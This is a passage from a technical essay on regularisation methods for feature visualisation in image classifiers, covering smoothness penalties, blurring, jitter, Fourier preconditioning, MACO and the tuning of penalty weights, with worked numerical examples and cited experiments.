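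Values of $\beta$ below 1 fit photographs better than larger values do. When the penalty is interpreted as a probability distribution, a difference $d$ between neighbouring pixels has a density proportional to $e^{-|d|^\beta}$, in suitable units. At $\beta = 0.5$, a difference of 16 is about 5 per cent as likely as a difference of 1. At $\beta = 1$ it is about three ten-millionths as likely, and at $\beta = 2$ it practically never happens. The density for $\beta = 0.5$ is the most realistic of the three because it falls slowly enough to allow for the few large differences at the edges of objects. Priors of this kind are usually called hyper-Laplacian.

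But smaller exponents make the spikes worse. In the example above, the penalty for the soft bump with $s = 2.5$ is 0.75 times the penalty for the spike at $\beta = 2$, 1.5 times at $\beta = 1$ and 2.4 times at $\beta = 0.5$. The most realistic exponent therefore has the strongest tendency to produce spikes, which photographs don't contain. This happens because the search returns the image with the lowest penalty, not a typical one, and a flat image with a few isolated spikes has a very low penalty.

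Mahendran and Vedaldi chose $\beta = 2$. Both 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes in their test image but gave a blurrier result than $\beta = 1$, and their 2014 paper describes the $\beta = 2$ reconstruction as "washed out". All these tests were inversions, where the loss ties the sampled pixels to particular values. Activation maximisation doesn't fix those values, so the argument applies there only to the extent that the gradient is concentrated on isolated pixels, which max-pooling and strides tend to cause.

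### Blurring the image at each step

A simpler way to discourage differences is to blur the image slightly as the search goes on. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.3 after every gradient step. Yosinski and colleagues used widths of 0.5 or 1, but blurred only every fourth step to save computation. They reasoned that several narrow blurs in a row are equivalent to one wider blur, and nearly so even if the image changes a little in between. (The widths combine as standard deviations do, so four blurs of width 0.5 equal one of width 1.)

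No penalty appears in such a program, but the blur acts as one. To see this, split the image into waves. Let $\omega$ be a wave's spatial frequency in radians per pixel, so that the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, which alternates from one pixel to the next, has $\omega = \pi$. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ leaves every wave where it is and multiplies its strength by

$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2} \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2}$$

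where the approximation is good for coarse waves. As with L2 decay, a gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on a penalty of $\lambda\omega^2X^2$ shrinks a wave of strength $X$ by a constant factor, here $1 - 2\epsilon\lambda\omega^2$. The two factors are the same when

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{4\epsilon}$$

Blurring is therefore a kind of L2 decay whose rate rises with the square of the frequency, which is how *Feature Visualization* describes it. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) uses a result from research on aligning medical images to show that blurring the image at each step is equivalent to penalising the squared slope of its brightness. This is essentially the $\beta = 2$ penalty, because neighbouring pixels in a wave of strength $X$ differ by at most $2\sin(\omega/2)X$, whose square is close to $\omega^2X^2$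 unless the wave is very fine.

One blur of width 1 leaves about 1 per cent of the finest pattern and 98 per cent of a wave 32 pixels long. It also softens sharp edges, because they are partly made up of fine waves.

As with decay, lowering the step size without changing the blur strengthens the penalty. When Nguyen and colleagues lowered the step size and blurred slightly more, many classes never reached 99 per cent confidence, although some of the pictures became clearer.

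The timing of the blurs also matters, because each gradient step's contribution goes through every later blur. Coarse shapes can build up over the whole run, while the finest details in the finished picture come almost entirely from the last few steps. This probably explains what Baust and colleagues saw when they visualised the "king crab" class of VGG19, a relative of VGG-VD-16. Smoothing the image at each step gave pictures with both coarse and fine structure, while smoothing only the gradient gave fine details alone. For the same reason, a program that blurs every fourth step will produce a crisper picture if it stops just before a blur than just after one.

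The shape of the filter also has an effect. Baust and colleagues compared the Gaussian with a Sobolev filter, which multiplies each wave by $1/(1 + \gamma\omega^2)$ for a chosen constant $\gamma$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the two filters agree on coarse waves, but at $\omega = \pi$ the Sobolev filter lets through about 17 per cent, compared with roughly 1 per cent for the Gaussian. In their experiments, the Sobolev filter gave sharper images and finer details.

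### Filters that spare edges

A bilateral filter also averages each pixel with its neighbours, but gives little weight to neighbours with a very different value. The new value of pixel $i$ is

$$x_i' = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2} \; e^{-(x_i - x_j)^2/2\tau^2}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two pixels and $\tau$ sets how large a difference counts as an edge. With $\tau$ at 25 grey levels, a neighbour that differs by 10 levels keeps 92 per cent of the weight that it would have in a Gaussian blur. A neighbour that differs by 100 levels keeps only 0.03 per cent, so the filter hardly mixes the two sides of a strong edge.

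In *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), Tyka applied this idea to GoogLeNet, an Inception network, and showed pictures for classes such as "tarantula", "pelican" and "artichoke". He credits Øygard and McDonald with being among the first to use filters as regularisers for class visualisation. The post doesn't include blurred versions of the same classes for comparison, and *Feature Visualization* calls the bilateral filter only a slight improvement on blurring.

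The gain is likely to be limited because the filter separates edges from noise by contrast alone. It preserves noise that has grown well past $\tau$ as if it were a real edge, and it removes faint texture even if the unit depends on it. Most searches start from faint noise, where nearly all differences are below $\tau$, so at first the filter behaves much like an ordinary blur. Baust and colleagues also note that $\tau$ is one more setting to adjust.

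A TV penalty with $\beta = 1$ can keep edges without such a threshold, but it is awkward for gradient ascent. Its derivative is undefined wherever neighbouring pixels are equal, which is the case throughout the flat patches that it favours. One workaround is to add a small constant to the steepness in the derivative's denominator. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took TV out of the objective altogether and made it a separate step. After each gradient step on the activation, their program looks for an image $z$ that is close to the current image $x$ but has low TV. In outline, it solves

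$$\min_z \; TV(z) + \kappa \lVert z - x \rVert^2$$

with 100 iterations of split Bregman, an algorithm for problems with undefined derivatives of this kind. Here $\kappa$ sets how closely $z$ must follow $x$, so a *small* value means strong smoothing.

It helps to work out what this inner step does to a simple shape. Take a bright square, $w$ pixels on each side, on a large flat background. If its height falls from $h$ to $h'$, the TV is $4wh'$ (using absolute differences) and the squared distance from the original is $w^2(h - h')^2$. The total is lowest when

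$$h - h' = \frac{2}{\kappa w}$$

The square gets fainter but its edges stay sharp. The loss depends on its width, not its height, so small shapes fade faster. At $\kappa = 0.1$, a single pixel loses 20 grey levels per step, or vanishes if it has fewer, while a square 20 pixels wide loses only one. To keep its height, each shape needs the next gradient step to restore what the smoothing removed, so the single pixel needs a gradient 20 times as large. TV can therefore remove static and keep outlines, but it also removes any real pattern made of small parts.

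Nguyen and colleagues used the inner step in a schedule that goes from strong smoothing to weak. Over the first three phases, each 150 iterations long, the closeness parameter rises from 0.001 to 0.08 to 2, while the step size for the activation falls from 11 to 6 to 1. They had noticed that heavy smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the middle of the image, and they wanted to establish that object before adding detail.

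They found the separate step slightly better than a penalty in the objective. TV alone gave fairly good pictures, and adding jitter did not visibly improve them. But a Gaussian blur worked as well as TV if they combined it with jitter and gradually reduced its radius during the run. This result, which they judged by eye, suggests that preserving edges throughout the run may matter less than it seems. If the smoothing is weak by the end, the last steps can restore edges that the early blurring removed.

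Baust and colleagues compared penalties without relying on human judgement. They took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, inverted its representation at a deep layer of one network, and gave the reconstruction to a second network to classify. DenseNet121 recognised 44.0 per cent of the VGG19 reconstructions made with a TV penalty, but only 13.8 per cent of those made with Sobolev smoothing of both the gradient and the image. With the networks' roles swapped, VGG19 recognised 5.9 per cent of the DenseNet121 reconstructions made with TV and 10.4 per cent of those made with the double smoothing. The better penalty differed between the two networks, so these figures give no general reason to prefer either.

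### A unit that responds to two frequencies

All these methods weaken fine patterns, whether or not the unit responds to them. For a linear unit, one can calculate exactly how much this distorts the picture. Suppose the unit has weight $w(\omega)$ on the wave of frequency $\omega$, and the objective combines an L2 penalty of strength $\mu$ with a $\beta = 2$ smoothness penalty of strength $\lambda$. Each wave then contributes

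$$w(\omega)X(\omega) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu + \lambda\omega^2)\,X(\omega)^2$$

to the objective, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best strength for it:

$$X(\omega) = \frac{w(\omega)}{\mu + \lambda\omega^2}$$

With $\mu = \lambda = 1$, this is the unit's weight divided by $1 + \omega^2$. (The Sobolev filter with $\gamma = 1$ does the same division, so the finished picture is a smoothed copy of the unit's weights.)

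Suppose the unit is equally sensitive to two waves, with frequencies 1 and 8 in arbitrary units, and both have a weight of 1. The coarse wave ends up with a strength of 1/2 and the fine wave with 1/65, so the coarse wave appears 32.5 times as strongly. If the coarse wave spans 60 grey levels, the fine wave spans fewer than two, and a viewer would conclude that the unit responds to a smooth, broad pattern.

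Checking the activation would not reveal the mistake, because at the same overall contrast the optimised picture scores 1.03 and a picture of the fine wave alone scores 1.00. An equal mixture of the two waves would score 1.41, but its penalty is too large for the optimisation to favour it. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers the ratio from 32.5 to 6.7, while increasing $\lambda$ moves the ratio towards 64, the square of the ratio between the frequencies. The two waves appear equally only at $\lambda = 0$, which removes the protection against static.

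One possible correction is to multiply each wave in the finished picture by $\mu + \lambda\omega^2$. For a linear unit, this recovers the weights exactly. For a deep network, it recovers the gradient at the final image, provided that the search has converged under these quadratic penalties. But that gradient also contains checkerboards from strides and pooling, which the correction amplifies along with all other fine detail. The penalty depends only on frequency, so it cannot separate fine patterns that the unit has learned to detect from those caused by the network's architecture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) similarly criticises penalties on neighbouring differences for suppressing genuine fine features, including edges, and producing images "of debatable validity".

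*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* contains a likely example of such a loss. It applies a TV penalty to the latent image, the compressed representation that a diffusion model works with. For one channel, every penalty weight tested smoothed away its characteristic fine, feather-like textures. Most of the sparse autoencoder features also looked most coherent without the penalty. The evidence is slight, since it comes from visual comparisons of six channels and six features. The runs without TV also still involved some smoothing, because they weakened the high frequencies in the gradient and started from an image the diffusion model had generated.

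## Random shifts and Fourier coordinates

A smoothness penalty weakens every fine pattern, including those that a unit has learned to detect. Changing the search procedure can be more selective. The program can shift the image randomly, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up, or it can search in Fourier coordinates, which let coarse structure form before fine structure. *Feature Visualization* combined both methods in 2017, and later work still uses the combination as a baseline.

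### Averaging over small movements

Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced jitter in 2015. Before each gradient step, the program shifts the image by a random few pixels, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the shift to the stored image. Random rotations and changes of scale work in the same way. If $\tau$ stands for a random transformation, the search is now looking for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\, a(\tau(x)) \,\big]$$

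which is the image with the highest average activation over all the transformations. The program never computes this average. Each step uses one random $\tau$, and over many steps the differences roughly cancel out.

The average can also be written as the activation minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau[a(\tau(x))] = a(x) - \big( a(x) - \mathbb{E}_\tau[a(\tau(x))] \big)$$

The term in large brackets is the average drop in activation when the image shifts. Unlike total variation, this penalty depends on the network. A fine pattern incurs no penalty if the unit responds to it just as strongly after a shift of a few pixels.

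The strided filter from the first section, with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, shows what jitter removes. If pixel values can range from −1 to 1, an image that repeats the weights in every 2×2 block scores 4 per block, while an image of ones scores 2. When the patterned image is shifted one pixel sideways, each −1 pixel is multiplied by a weight of 1, and the weight of −1 is multiplied by a pixel of 1, so the block scores $1 + 1 - 1 - 1 = 0$. A shift downwards or diagonally also gives 0. Averaged over the four alignments, the patterned image scores 1 per block and the plain image still scores 2, so the plain image now scores higher. Away from the borders, the average gradient is also the same at every pixel, because each pixel is multiplied by all four weights equally often.

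Deeper networks need larger shifts. The alignment repeats every two pixels after one stride-2 stage, but every 16 pixels after four. Jittering by a single pixel evens out only the finest of these patterns.

Real features survive jitter when the objective sums a whole channel. The channel applies the same filter at every position, so an eye or a patch of fine stripes scores about the same wherever it lands. But a single neuron responds to a fixed part of the image. For a linear neuron, jitter has the same effect as blurring its weights by averaging shifted copies of them. If all shifts of up to 8 pixels either way are equally likely, the finest pattern keeps 6 per cent of its weight and a wave 32 pixels long keeps 60 per cent. With shifts of up to 16 pixels, the 32-pixel wave almost disappears too. Pooling makes real neurons more tolerant of shifts than linear ones, but heavy jitter can still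 erase coarse structure from a single-neuron visualisation.

Rotation and scaling move points near the edge of an image more than points near its centre. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, but a point 10 pixels from the centre by less than one. Used alone, rotation and scaling would therefore leave more static in the middle of the picture than at its edges. Both usually interpolate between pixels, which blurs the image slightly.

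*Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations seem very effective, especially when combined with a more general regulariser for high frequencies. Lucid, the library released with the article, includes a notebook that reproduces the comparison for one channel of GoogLeNet, using one-pixel jitter, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to about 10 per cent. The notebook leaves the image coordinates at their default settings. Lucent, a PyTorch version of the library, uses Fourier coordinates and colour decorrelation by default. If Lucid's defaults are the same, the demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of the transformations.

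Baust and colleagues, however, saw no significant improvement when they added jitter and gradually increased the image size in their runs for the "daisy" class on three networks. They suggest that smoothing the image at every step had already regularised it strongly. Nguyen and colleagues had also seen no visible gain from adding jitter to a TV penalty. These are judgements by eye on a few classes, but they fit the idea that jitter helps most when nothing else is suppressing the static.

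### The recipe from 2017

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* with 2,560 steps of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours. At each step the program applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
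4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Jitter it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

There are 55 combinations of scale and angle, so a full run uses each about 47 times. The first jitter comes before the rotation, so the point the picture rotates around changes from step to step. The recipe has no explicit smoothness penalty and relies on the transformations and the Fourier coordinates to protect against static.

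### Blurring the gradient

Øygard tried a simpler version of the same idea in 2015, when he blurred the gradient before adding it to the image. This has a different long-run effect from blurring the image itself. Suppose a blur multiplies a wave by $g$, and the unit's gradient for that wave is the same at every step. If the program blurs the image at each step, the wave levels off at $g/(1-g)$ steps' worth of gradient. If the program blurs only the gradient, the wave grows by $g$ steps' worth each time, without limit.

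A Gaussian blur of width 1 multiplies a wave's amplitude by a factor $g$, which is 0.98 for a wave 32 pixels long and 0.007 for the finest pattern. Blurring the image at every step limits the coarse wave to about 51 steps' worth of growth and the finest pattern to 0.007, a ratio of roughly 7,000 to 1. Blurring the gradient instead gives a ratio of 136 to 1, and both waves keep growing. A fine pattern can therefore still form if the gradient keeps adding to it, which is why *Feature Visualization* questions whether gradient blurring is a regulariser.

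The article describes it instead as preconditioning, a technique from optimisation that rescales the directions of search so that some kinds of change happen faster than others. Let the program store coordinates $z$ and compute the image as $x = Mz$, where $M$ is a fixed invertible matrix. If $g$ now stands for the gradient with respect to the image, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $M^\top g$, and a step of plain gradient ascent gives

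$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon M^\top g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon M M^\top g$$

The image moves along $MM^\top g$ instead of $g$. But $M^\top g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero, so the optimal images do not change.

Baust and colleagues reach a similar filter by asking what "steepest" means. The steepest direction is the one that raises the activation most per unit of distance moved, so it depends on how one measures distance. The ordinary gradient measures a change $v$ by its sum of squared pixel values. A Sobolev gradient also counts the change in slope:

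$$\lVert v \rVert^2_{H^1} = \sum v^2 + \gamma \sum \lVert \nabla v \rVert^2$$

This measure multiplies the squared length of a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $1 + \gamma\omega^2$, so the steepest direction is the ordinary gradient with each frequency's component divided by that factor. This is the Sobolev filter of the previous section. With $\gamma = 1$ and a unit equally sensitive to frequencies 1 and 8, the wave of frequency 1 grows 32.5 times as fast as the wave of frequency 8. A quadratic smoothness penalty gave the same ratio in the finished picture, but here the ratio applies only to the speed of growth.

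Other measures of distance can make the high-frequency problem worse. If distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel, the steepest direction is the pattern of signs described in the first section, and *Feature Visualization* finds that this pattern contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient.

In the inversion test from the previous section, filtering only the gradient performed about as well as a TV penalty. DenseNet121 recognised 43.5 per cent of the VGG19 reconstructions, compared with 44.0 per cent for TV, and VGG19 recognised 4.5 per cent of the DenseNet121 reconstructions, compared with 5.9 per cent for TV. A Sobolev filter is also easier to program, since it is an ordinary convolution and avoids TV's undefined derivatives.

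### Fourier coordinates

*Feature Visualization* chose its coordinates to match the statistics of photographs. In a photograph, the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on how far apart they are and in which direction, and much less on where they are in the frame. When that holds exactly, the strengths of the waves in the Fourier transform are uncorrelated. They are still very unequal, because photographs have a roughly $1/f$ spectrum, so the program stores a number $z(\omega)$ for each wave and divides it by the frequency:

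$$X(\omega) = \frac{z(\omega)}{\omega}$$

A typical photograph then has stored values of about the same size at every frequency. The constant component, with $\omega = 0$, needs its own rule. Lucent lets the user set how steeply the scale falls with frequency, with a default power of 1. The scaling also changes the starting image, because random noise in $z$ produces cloud-like patterns instead of static.

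For the linear unit that is equally sensitive to frequencies 1 and 8, plain gradient ascent applies the scale of $1/\omega$ twice, once in the gradient for $z$ and once in the conversion back to an image. The first step therefore favours the coarse wave by $8^2 = 64$ to 1. Adam divides each coordinate's average gradient by its recent size, so on the first step every coordinate of $z$ moves by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. The scale then applies only in the conversion back to an image, and the ratio is about 8 to 1.

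To see what happens later, give each wave an objective with a definite end point, $X - \tfrac{1}{2}X^2$, which is highest at $X = 1$ for both frequencies. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 gives

| Steps | Strength at frequency 1 | Strength at frequency 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 64 : 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 13 : 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.8 : 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 : 1 |

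The number of steps is part of the prior. The optimum has equal amounts of both waves, but someone who stopped after 10 steps would see a smooth image and might conclude that the unit responds more strongly to coarse patterns.

This objective has only one optimum. Deep networks have many, and there the coordinates can decide which of them the search ends up at. Suppose a unit responds to either wave but less well to a mixture, and that the objective is

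$$X_1^2 + X_8^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(X_1^4 + X_8^4\big) - 2X_1^2X_8^2$$

For positive strengths, the objective has two equally good optima, the coarse wave alone at strength 1 and the fine wave alone at strength 1. If the search starts at $X_1 = 0.1$ and $X_8 = 0.2$, plain gradient ascent with small steps in the original coordinates increases the fine wave's lead and ends with the fine wave alone. With the same objective and starting image, ascent in the scaled coordinates ends with the coarse wave alone, because the coarse wave moves 64 times as fast for the same gradient. It gets close to full strength before the fine wave has changed much, and the mixed term then pushes the fine wave down.

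For a linear unit with no penalty, the gradient is constant, so under Adam every coordinate of $z$ with a nonzero gradient grows at the same rate. The picture then has a $1/f$ spectrum regardless of how sensitive the unit is to each frequency. The effect is weaker in a deep network, where gradients change from step to step and coordinates with inconsistent gradients make less progress. Even so, a natural-looking balance of coarse and fine detail in one of these pictures is weak evidence about the unit, because the coordinates and the optimiser tend to produce that balance anyway.

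The optima do change if the program penalises the stored coordinates. Since $z = \omega X$, ordinary L2 decay on $z$ penalises $\omega^2X^2$, which is the quadratic smoothness penalty of the previous section.

### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform leaves the colour channels correlated. A pixel in a photograph that is bright in red is usually bright in green and blue too. *Feature Visualization* measures this correlation in the training set as a 3×3 covariance matrix $C$, and uses a Cholesky decomposition to find a triangular matrix $M$ with $MM^\top = C$. The program then searches over decorrelated colours $u$ and displays $Mu$.

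By the same algebra as before, a plain gradient step changes the displayed colour by $\epsilon Cg$. Suppose each channel has variance 1 and each pair has correlation 0.9. If a unit's gradient is purely red, $g = (1, 0, 0)$, the colour moves along $(1, 0.9, 0.9)$, which is almost grey. Brightness changes 28 times as fast as hue. A short run will therefore give muted colours even for a unit that is strongly selective for one hue, much as it gives a smooth image for a unit that responds to fine detail.

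Many different matrices satisfy $MM^\top = C$. Plain gradient ascent gives the same result with all of them, but Adam doesn't, because it rescales each coordinate separately. With the Cholesky matrix, Adam's first step for the red gradient is still along $(1, 0.9, 0.9)$. With the symmetric square root of $C$, all three coordinates have positive gradients, so Adam moves them equally and the step is pure grey. The choice of matrix matters in practice because the published description and Lucid's code seem to differ. Users in a 2020 forum thread, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, noticed that the matrix in the code is not triangular, so it cannot come directly from a Cholesky decomposition.

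### Regularisation or a faster search?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert leave open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser by changing which optimum the search finds. They note that ordinary gradient ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps increases exponentially, which suggests that it is approaching similar images very slowly. But they also note that the preconditioner still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser is switched off.

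The reduction in high frequencies is weak evidence that the preconditioner leads to a different optimum, because a search that merely delays fine patterns would also show fewer of them at any practical stopping point. A better test would be to continue optimising a finished image from the preconditioned search in ordinary pixel coordinates. If static builds up steadily, the preconditioner had only postponed it, but if the image hardly changes, the preconditioner had found an optimum that looks natural. They also warn that fair comparisons are hard because the settings differ between methods.

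Later evidence from larger networks suggests that postponement is at least part of the explanation. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used the 2017 coordinates to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that boosting low frequencies stops working when a network is very deep, though they did not test depth separately from the other differences between these networks.

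### Fixing the spectrum

Their solution is MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), the method that appeared in the first section as MaCo. It removes the choice of spectrum from the search altogether, by fixing the magnitude $r$ of each wave at its photographic average and optimising only the phase $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

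Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The search starts from random phases, so the first image looks like clouds. Because every magnitude is fixed, optimisation cannot add high-frequency energy, and there is no $\lambda$ to set. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the sum of squared pixel values, so MACO limits total contrast, as Erhan and colleagues did, although individual pixels can still be extreme.

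Fel and colleagues justify the choice with studies of human vision, which they interpret as showing that people recognise objects by phase and not by magnitude. However, one of the five papers they cite for this is titled *Image phase or amplitude? Rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process*. Experiments on people also cannot determine whether the *network* uses phase or magnitude, which is what matters for feature visualisation.

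The MACO paper tested the method on the class scores of two transformers, ViT and FlexiViT, and a convolutional network, ResNet50V2, with 500 images per method. The baselines were the 2017 Fourier method and direct optimisation of pixels (called CBR), both with ten transformations from Lucid. MACO ran for 256 steps and used only two transformations: uniform noise between -0.1 and 0.1, and random crops averaging 25 per cent of the image, enlarged to full size.

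The plausibility score is the distance from a picture to photographs of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the distribution of the pictures with that of photographs, using the last layer of an Inception network. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Measure and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
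| Plausibility, Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Plausibility, pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID, MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| FID, Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| FID, pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |

MACO scores best in every comparison, but its lead in FID is small, and under 2 per cent on ResNet50V2. The gap is wider in a third test, which measured how often six other classifiers classified the pictures correctly. For ResNet50V2, they did so for 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's pictures and 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier method's. For ViT, the ranges were 48 to 84 per cent for MACO and 25 to 62 per cent for the Fourier method.

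Plausibility and FID scores both improve when images resemble photographs, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance. Fel and colleagues excluded learned priors from the comparison because they would automatically score well on FID. The same objection applies, though less strongly, to MACO's use of a spectrum averaged over ImageNet.

In a separate set of measurements on FlexiViT, they also removed MACO's components one at a time. Without its crops and noise, MACO had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without transformations. With them, MACO had an FID of 208.1, compared with 259.0 for the Fourier method with its own transformations. On this measure, the fixed spectrum does little by itself. That makes sense, since a natural spectrum with random phases produces only cloud-like images, and the phases can also contain adversarial patterns. No run combined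 the 2017 coordinates with MACO's crops and noise, so the crops may account for much of the improvement.

A study with 174 people tested whether the pictures helped them predict a network's output, rather than scoring the pictures by resemblance to photographs. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would get the higher score for a class. Those who had seen MACO pictures of the class chose correctly more often than those who had seen pictures from the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no pictures. This is the best evidence for MACO, but all the units were output classes, so a participant who recognises a llama in a MACO picture can guess that covering the llama lowers the score without learning anything else about the network.

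### Units that a fixed spectrum misrepresents

The cost of fixing the magnitudes is easiest to see with a linear unit. If its weight for a wave has size $|w(\omega)|$ and phase $\theta(\omega)$, its activation is proportional to

$$\sum_\omega |w(\omega)| \, r(\omega) \cos\big(\varphi(\omega) - \theta(\omega)\big)$$

Every term is largest at $\varphi = \theta$, whatever the size of the weight. MACO therefore recovers the unit's phases but not its sensitivity to different frequencies. With a $1/f$ spectrum, MACO's picture for the unit with equal weights on frequencies 1 and 8 has a coarse wave eight times as strong as the fine one. It produces the same picture for a unit with a hundredth of the weight on the coarse wave. If the unit ignores a wave completely, that wave keeps its random starting phase and appears in the picture as cloud-like noise.

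Real units are nonlinear, but the restriction on the image is the same. A unit that detects smooth sky or blurred backgrounds gets a picture with as much fine detail as an average photograph. A unit that detects regular stripes or wire mesh gets the average amount of every wave, although its ideal image concentrates its energy in a few. For a unit that detects fine grain, the grain comes out too faint. The average spectrum also has a fixed balance of orientations, so a unit that responds only to vertical lines gets a picture with horizontal structure.

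The random crops reduce these effects somewhat. The constraint applies to the whole image, so one region can be smooth while detail collects elsewhere, and enlarging a crop makes its patterns coarser. MACO also produces a transparency mask, which sums the gradient magnitude at each pixel over the run and fades out areas where the total is small. The mask can hide leftover cloud, but it cannot correct the spectrum of the areas that stay visible.

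Fel and colleagues acknowledge the problem in general terms. They note that an informative picture, such as one that reveals a misleading cue the network relies on, may have to depart from the natural spectrum and could score worse on their own measures.

The default MACO settings in the Xplique software library differ from those in the published experiments, which matters for anyone reproducing the method. The library's documentation, *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, gives defaults of 32 crops per step, noise of 0.08, and a crop size that falls from 50 to 5 per cent of the image during the run. The published experiments drew crop sizes around a constant average of 25 per cent.

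Researchers were still using MACO at the end of 2025. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses it in a system that explains a classifier's decisions in words. The system finds the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, makes a MACO picture that activates them together, and matches the picture to short descriptions. To test whether the pictures preserve what drove the original prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy on them. It was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but 0.11 for a ViT. Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the ViT's accuracy to 0.99 but lowered ResNet-50's to 0.83. The prior was the same in every case, so the ViT's poor result with neurons is due at least as much to the choice of unit as to the fixed spectrum.

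## Setting the strength of each constraint

MACO has no weight to choose, but a search that relies on penalties, blurs or random shifts needs a strength for each of them. No formula gives the right strength, so researchers put the terms on a common scale, try several strengths and choose partly by looking at the pictures.

### A procedure

The steps below work for both activation maximisation and inversion.

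1. Measure each penalty on a few ordinary photographs, and find the unit's highest activation over a larger collection. Divide each term by its reference value, so that it comes to about one for a reasonable image. The relative squared distance used in inversion needs no further scaling.
2. Give every term a weight of one. Keep the starting noise, the step size and the number of steps the same in all runs.
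3. Change one weight at a time, in factors of ten.
4. For each run, record the activation or reconstruction error and the value of every penalty, all before weighting.
5. Look at the pictures side by side. If one is too rough and the next too smooth, try a weight in between, about three times the smaller one.
6. Repeat the chosen setting from several different noise images.

Small changes in weight are hard to see. For the linear unit that is equally sensitive to frequencies 1 and 8, raising the smoothness weight from 1 to 1.2 changes the ratio of coarse to fine detail by only 9 per cent, while a tenfold cut changes it almost fivefold. Trying several weights is also quick. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi needed a few minutes on an ordinary processor to produce one picture from a deep layer, so four weights with three starting images each would have taken less than an hour.

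### One set of constants, worked through

Mahendran and Vedaldi report that this normalisation makes a very significant difference, and that without it they had to tune the parameters carefully for each type of representation. Their defaults are:

| Constant | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 1 | weight on the loss |
| $\alpha$ | 6 | exponent of the range penalty |
| $\beta$ | 2 | exponent of the smoothness penalty |
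| $B$ | 80 | typical length of a pixel's colour vector |
| $B_+$ | $2B = 160$ | hard limit |
| $V$ | $B/6.5 \approx 12.3$ | typical steepness, in grey levels per pixel |
| Steps | 300 | length of the run |

An ordinary photograph scores about 1 on each penalty. In static where every colour vector has length 80 and points in a random direction, the squared difference between two neighbours averages $2 \times 80^2 = 12{,}800$. Each pixel has two such differences, so the smoothness penalty is about $25{,}600/12.3^2 \approx 169$.

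In inversion, a blank image has no penalty, and its loss is about 1 if its representation is close to zero, so its total is about $C$. The best image's total can be no higher, so its penalties cannot add up to more than about $C$. An exact copy of an ordinary photograph has no loss and penalties of about 2. At $C = 1$ the blank image has a lower total than the copy, so the result has to be fainter or smoother than the photograph. At $C = 300$ the copy has a much lower total than the blank image, but static can also have a lower total than the blank image if its loss is below 0.43.

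Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore raise $C$ above 1 for some inversions. For AlexNet they use 300 up to the third convolutional layer, 100 for the fourth, 20 for the fifth and 1 for all later layers. Changing $C$ does not change the hard limit.

They limit jitter according to the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between the image regions that neighbouring neurons respond to. The number of possible shifts along each axis is a quarter of the stride, or four for a stride of 16. Jitter therefore covers only a quarter of the possible alignments along each axis, and much of the smoothing comes from the penalty. In inversion, they finish with 50 steps without jitter at a tenth of the step size, which slightly reduces the error.

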